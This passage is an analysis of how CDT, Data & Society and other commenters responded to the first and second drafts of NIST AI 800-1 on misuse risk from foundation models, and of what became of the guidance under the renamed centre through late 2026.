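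ICLE had a better argument about who should act. It wanted responsibility to fall on what law and economics calls the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Sometimes this will be the deployer, which supports CDT's request for better information and tools. ICLE's first choice was for regulators to respond to harms they have observed. Waiting for harm makes sense for a product that its maker can withdraw, but much less for published weights. Its second choice was NTIA's marginal-risk test, and NIST had already told developers to estimate marginal risk.

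Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, complained that the institute had assumed that models are centrally controlled. In a summary of its comments, it said that the practices disproportionately burdened all but a few very large companies, and that some did not fit models that people build together and distribute freely. It proposed that the institute define "gradients of access", from a chat window to a full download, and describe the risks at each level.

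The institute had told developers to consider different levels of access, but not what risks to expect at each. Mozilla's proposal would have made the choice less all-or-nothing. A developer worried about open weights might, for example, let customers fine-tune the model on its servers and give the weights only to selected researchers. CDT and Data & Society, which wrote mostly about whether to release a model, could have used this idea.

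### Showing the reasoning behind a threshold

Under Practice 2.1, CDT and Data & Society wanted developers to document the whole calculation behind a risk threshold, including whether they had counted benefits and costs and how much weight they gave each. They accepted that the institute probably could not prescribe a formula, but said it could specify which factors belong in the calculation.

The two groups criticised Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by name. Each company had a framework for deciding whether to release a model or which safeguards to use, but none of the versions available in September 2024 explained in detail how to weigh risks, benefits and costs against one another. The groups wrote that several AI companies had repeatedly claimed to do this before a release, and that the public should be able to see whether and how they did it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute had cited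 the same three frameworks in an endnote about lists of threat profiles, but it offered developers no comparable examples for weighing risks against benefits.

Suppose a company has built an open-weight model for clinics that cannot send patient records to an outside server. One of its threat profiles concerns fraudsters who write phishing messages. The company will not release the model if it makes a phishing campaign more than 50% cheaper than it would be with existing tools, and its tests suggest a saving of 40%. Following the first draft, the company publishes the threshold, the test results and its conclusion that the saving is below the threshold, so the release looks sound.

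CDT's documentation would also include the history of that threshold. Perhaps it was 30% until the test results arrived, and managers then raised it because they expected clinics to benefit. They might have estimated that benefit from a sales forecast, and perhaps nobody estimated the losses to phishing victims. The release could still be right, since the clinics' need is real. But a reader could now ask whether an existing open model would serve the clinics as well, and why the company quantified the benefits but not the harm.

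The example also shows a tension between two of CDT's requests. A company sets a threshold in advance partly to bind itself before it has a finished model and a launch date to meet. The threshold is a much weaker constraint if the company can raise it in response to later findings about benefits, as CDT and Data & Society wanted and the first draft already allowed. Publishing the reasons for each change is then the main protection against a company adjusting its limits to fit its results.

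### The temptation to overstate benefits

CDT and Data & Society warned that developers could abuse a benefits test by overestimating benefits, overvaluing them or failing to spell them out. Developers have an incentive to do this because they gain from a release while most of the harm falls on other people. Benefits are also easy to describe in broad terms, and outsiders will find it difficult to disprove a claim that a model will advance medical research.

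CDT's own March comments show how easily this can happen, even to an organization with no product to sell. CDT cited research finding that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software did not exist. It warned that open source's past did not guarantee similar results for AI, and added evidence about open models, including more than 100 million downloads of Meta's Llama models. But the 3.5 figure measures the value of all open-source software, and the downloads measure interest in a whole family of models. Neither measures how much the world would lose if one developer kept one new model behind an API. CDT held the risks to a stricter standard, asking for evidence of what open models added to existing dangers.

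NTIA avoided this imbalance by applying its three conditions to benefits as well as risks. A developer following the same rule could not count benefits that a closed release would also bring or that existing open models already provide. In the clinic example, privacy would count because the clinics need a model they can run themselves, but only to the extent that the new model served them better than the open models they could already download. CDT and Data & Society did not ask for this rule, which would have made their benefits test considerably harder to abuse.

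Disclosure alone is a weaker check because a company can publish a long and persuasive account of a decision it made for commercial reasons. Someone has to read the account and be free to object. The U.S. AI Safety Institute already wanted independent people to receive the documentation for every practice, so adding an item under Practice 2.1 that asked for the reasons behind each threshold would also have shown them how the company weighed the risks.

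## The second draft, CDT's March 2025 reply and the fate of the guidance

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office, the U.S. AI Safety Institute published its second draft. The draft reworded the seven objectives and added long appendices on measuring misuse risk, on chemical and biological weapons, and on cyber attacks. CDT and Data & Society got part of what they had asked for, but the institute also removed some passages on independent scrutiny that had supported their case.

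### The drafts compared

| Request of September 2024 | First draft | Second draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover bias, discrimination and hallucination | Excluded all three by name | No mention of them, and no practice that covers them | Not met |
| Recommend consulting social scientists, public health experts, advocacy groups and likely targets | External experts "with relevant expertise" | "Experts", without these groups | Not met |
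| Tell deployers how far to trust tests and safeguards | One sentence on steps deployers should take | The same sentence, plus advice to deployers themselves | Partly met |
| List tools for deployers in Appendix B | None | None | Not met |
| Put subject experts and more diverse people on red teams | Independent external experts who can achieve the team's goal | Expertise, diversity and independence as factors to consider | Met, but with weaker independence |
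| Brief red teams on known ways around safeguards | As much information as an attacker would have | The same | Not met |
| Test models in realistic settings | A "realistic deployment context", undefined | Tests with safeguards, without them, and inside a product | Met |
| Use qualitative evidence and explain the limits of proxy tests | Allow for gaps between proxy and real ability | Qualitative assessments, and an appendix on what each kind of test can show | Mostly met |
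| Document how the developer weighs risks and benefits | Document the thresholds | Document the criteria for choosing safeguards | Partly met |
| Leave room for open-weight release | Widen access only when risk is within tolerance | Staged release, and advice for weights already public | Mostly met |

CDT can't take sole credit for these changes, since many other commenters wanted similar ones. Stanford HAI and ICLE had both argued for marginal risk, and the Frontier Model Forum had recommended testing the complete system as well as the underlying model. Mozilla had complained about the burden on smaller developers, and the institute now accepts that practices may vary with a developer's size and resources.

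SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, had asked the institute to admit the limits of current measurement and label some practices "aspirational". MIRI had made a similar request. The institute added a footnote conceding that developers may be unable to fully achieve some objectives given the state of the science, but didn't say which ones.

### A narrower scope

The second draft no longer mentions that bias is out of scope. The U.S. AI Safety Institute states only that the document "does not address all important risks from foundation models", and again refers developers to other guidance. Elsewhere, the institute narrowed the scope. The first draft's introduction concerned deliberate misuse "to cause harm", whereas the second's specifies harm to public safety or national security. The institute also removed deception from the introduction's examples of misuse.

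CSAM and NCII remain in scope, but the second draft gives them less attention. The first draft listed them among the known risks to consider when writing threat profiles. The equivalent passage in the second draft mentions only CBRN weapons and automated cyber attacks, and neither CSAM nor NCII has its own appendix. This is a loss for CDT and Data & Society, because their argument for social expertise was strongest for NCII.

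The chemical and biological appendix does contain some of the information about attackers that they wanted. The institute suggests distinguishing organised violent groups, individual scientists, and lone actors with little expertise, and comparing their laboratory experience, time, materials and access to models. It expects this information to come from government agencies and subject-matter experts, and doesn't mention social scientists. It also suggests considering unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise, even though the document excludes accidents.

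The institute is now much more explicit about marginal risk. The guidance applies only to the "additional or novel" risk that a model introduces, and the baseline for comparison includes existing models. This is sensible for a single release, but the institute didn't tell developers to track the total increase in risk across releases, a gap that NTIA had warned about. If five successive models each cut the cost of an attack by 10%, no developer would find a large marginal risk, yet the attack would end up about 41% cheaper.

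### Open weights and deployers

CDT and Data & Society had worried that developers would read the first draft as an instruction to withhold any model with a risk they couldn't remove. The second draft makes that reading much harder to justify. Under it, developers who cannot adequately manage the risk should consider modifying or delaying the deployment; the institute dropped the word "canceled". In Appendix B, the last resort changed from not developing the model at all to delaying its development.

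The appendix also presents open release as a staged process. A developer might offer the model through an API first and publish the weights once it understands the effects. If the weights are already public, it can collect reports of misuse and work with hosting platforms against versions that people distribute for harmful purposes. This is useful advice, though a delay only helps if the developer learns something or finds a better safeguard in the meantime.

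For everyone other than the developer, the main addition is a section with advice for eight kinds of actor:

- companies that provide computing power
- platforms that host models
- companies that adapt models, build applications or deploy them
- app stores and other distribution platforms
- outside evaluators and auditors
- academics and other external researchers
- government agencies
- users and the public

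Deployers, for example, should start from the information the developer gives them, then pay particular attention to safeguards and monitoring. But the institute did little to improve that information, keeping the first draft's single sentence on sharing steps against misuse. It put the warning about fragile safeguards in its list of general challenges instead, where it now calls them "often underdeveloped and brittle" because a model that refuses a harmful request will often comply when an attacker rewords it.

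Under Practice 6.3, the developer should also summarise the possible limitations of its evaluations and safeguards, but the institute marks this summary "for internal use". CDT and Data & Society wanted deployers to receive similar information. Practice 7.2 names deployers among those who should get information about risk management, so a developer might share the summary with them, but it could easily cite the label as a reason not to.

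The institute also did not add the toolkits that the two groups had praised Meta and Google for publishing. Appendix B has a new row on cooperation across the supply chain, but it covers fixing weaknesses in computer infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and filtering out fraud.

### Thresholds and independent scrutiny

The biggest change to the reasoning behind a release is in Practice 2.1. A developer now matches the model's expected capabilities with suitable safeguards and other mitigations, rather than setting risk thresholds. It should document its procedure and criteria and explain why the measures are adequate.

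This gives outsiders more of the reasoning, as CDT and Data & Society had asked, but on a different question. In the earlier clinic example, the company would now explain why it chose a particular filter against phishing and why it thinks the filter is good enough. It would no longer have to publish its 50% limit, and it still wouldn't have to say that the limit used to be 30%.

Under Practice 5.3, a developer should still document that a deployment falls within its risk tolerance, but no practice now recommends defining or publishing that tolerance. A company can therefore report that it stayed within a limit it hasn't published.

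The institute also loosened its advice on who should check the developer's work. It had told developers to rely on red teams of external experts who were "meaningfully independent". In the second draft, independence is one factor among several, alongside domain expertise, diversity of perspectives and a lack of conflicting incentives. CDT and Data & Society had asked for expertise and diversity, but a company could now read the advice as allowing it to use a well-qualified team of its own employees.

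Practice 7.2 changed in the same direction. The U.S. AI Safety Institute originally wanted developers to share their documentation with independent recipients who were free to disclose failings publicly, and the stated purpose was accountability. In the second draft, the purpose is "to advance the science of AI safety", and the recipients are other developers, deployers and companies in the supply chain. The institute still asks developers to publish transparency reports and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. But it no longer asks them to give the fuller record to people who can hold them to account, which was the main check on developers overstating their models' benefits.

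### What CDT said in March 2025

In its comments, CDT called the second draft "a marked improvement" and was pleased that it included several themes from the September filing. CDT particularly welcomed the recommendations for actors other than developers.

CDT also praised "more robust guidance" on weighing a model's benefits against its risks, but this is hard to reconcile with the practices themselves. The institute had deleted the recommendation to weigh potential benefits when setting thresholds, and Practice 2.1 now refers more narrowly to the costs and benefits of *mitigations*. The second draft mentions the model's own benefits only in passing, as a factor that may change a developer's tolerance for risk. The guidance on choosing safeguards did improve, but CDT had asked for more.

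CDT's position on scope changed more noticeably. In September, CDT and Data & Society had written that excluding bias, discrimination and hallucination would be "a significant failure". In March, CDT wrote that the document "understandably" did not address every important risk, since a single document could not practically cover them all. It asked only that developers continue to manage the excluded risks, using NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Generative AI Profile.

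CDT gave no reason for the change. It described the excluded problems as improper biases in models and the facilitation of unlawful discrimination, and did not repeat the argument that people can misuse a model to discriminate on purpose. It also thanked the institute for making the limited scope more explicit, although the institute had made it less explicit on bias by deleting the words stating that bias was excluded.

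### Three new requests

CDT first asked for developers to involve independent experts from several disciplines. It wanted developers to consult these experts on threat profiles and test design, put them on red teams, and let independent evaluators examine a model before deployment. CDT thought developers should not rely exclusively on their own employees, who have an interest in the result of a risk assessment. It accepted that some information is too sensitive to share freely and suggested ways to protect it.

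This would have restored much of what the institute had removed, though CDT didn't mention the earlier wording. CDT also narrowed its case for social science to the practical argument that someone has to find out how likely attackers would behave, or how people usually make and spread NCII, and that social scientists are better trained for this than engineers. This argument is easier for a sceptical developer to accept than the broader one from September because it doesn't require agreement about the scope of the guidance.

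CDT's second request was for a specific reason for each piece of documentation, because a technical log for the developer's own engineers will be of little use to a deployer. The institute had described documentation as useful for "internal record-keeping or external information sharing", without saying which document served which purpose. CDT also wanted developers to consult the intended readers and collect their feedback, and suggested that platforms such as Hugging Face, which hosts models, could set norms for the documentation.

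Stating the intended audience would have exposed the problem with the summary of weak safeguards. To justify keeping that summary internal, the institute would have had to explain why deployers don't need it. CDT's request was fairly general and did not use this example.

The third request, on privacy, was not among the six in the September filing. The institute already recommended monitoring for misuse "while maintaining privacy of users", and scanning conversations automatically first so that people read fewer of them. CDT thought this was too little, because users often type highly sensitive information into chatbots and developers should not search through all of it indiscriminately. It wanted the institute to recommend techniques that reveal only anonymised, aggregated information, and cited a 2024 paper by Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic on a system called Clio.

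In Clio, a language model reads each conversation and writes a short summary that leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a language model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that involve too few users or conversations, then automatically checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Staff can then see, for example, that many people are asking for help with phishing messages, without reading what any of them wrote.

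This does improve privacy, but it doesn't remove the conflict. A machine still processes all the conversations, and a description of a group doesn't tell the developer which account to block. The minimum group size protects people with unusual problems, but it could also hide a single user who is trying to make a biological weapon, which is a particular difficulty for this guidance. A developer worried about rare, catastrophic misuse would still need a classifier that flags individual conversations, and rules about when a person may read them. CDT asked for techniques that both protect privacy and detect dangerous misuse, and Clio is much better evidence for privacy protection than for detection.

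### After March 2025

The institute had cited Executive Order 14110, the National AI Initiative Act and a national security memorandum of October 2024 as the basis for the second draft. President Trump revoked the executive order in January, and NIST kept the comment period open until 15 March.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described CAISI that month as industry's main contact in the government for testing and research on commercial AI, and said it would remain within NIST.

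By November 2026 the centre had a third name, which appears on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The name follows Trump's campaign to replace "AI" with "SI", short for "super intelligence", which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* The centre is still tasked with writing guidelines, but these are to concern the security of AI systems. Its evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks", and NIST's examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, with no mention of CSAM or NCII.

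The administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the plan called for removing "onerous regulations". The plan also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, the guidance that was supposed to cover everything else.

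That recommendation undercuts the position CDT took four months earlier, when it accepted a narrow document on misuse partly because developers could turn to the framework for guidance on other harms. If NIST removes misinformation from the framework as well, developers will have less official guidance on one of the harms that CDT and Data & Society had wanted in NIST AI 800-1 from the start.

In early December 2026, the centre's news list showed the second draft of NIST AI 800-1 but no final version. NIST has continued the series with other documents. NIST AI 800-3 deals with the statistics of evaluating language models, and NIST AI 800-4 with practices and challenges after deployment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated tests and was open for comment until 31 March 2026.

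The newest draft is closer to the subject of misuse. On 24 November 2026 the centre asked for comments on guidance for measuring "uplift", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The second draft of NIST AI 800-1 had described uplift studies as tests in which people attempt a task with an AI system's help, such as novices troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. These studies can give a developer much better evidence of marginal risk than exam questions can. The comment period runs until 22 February 2027.
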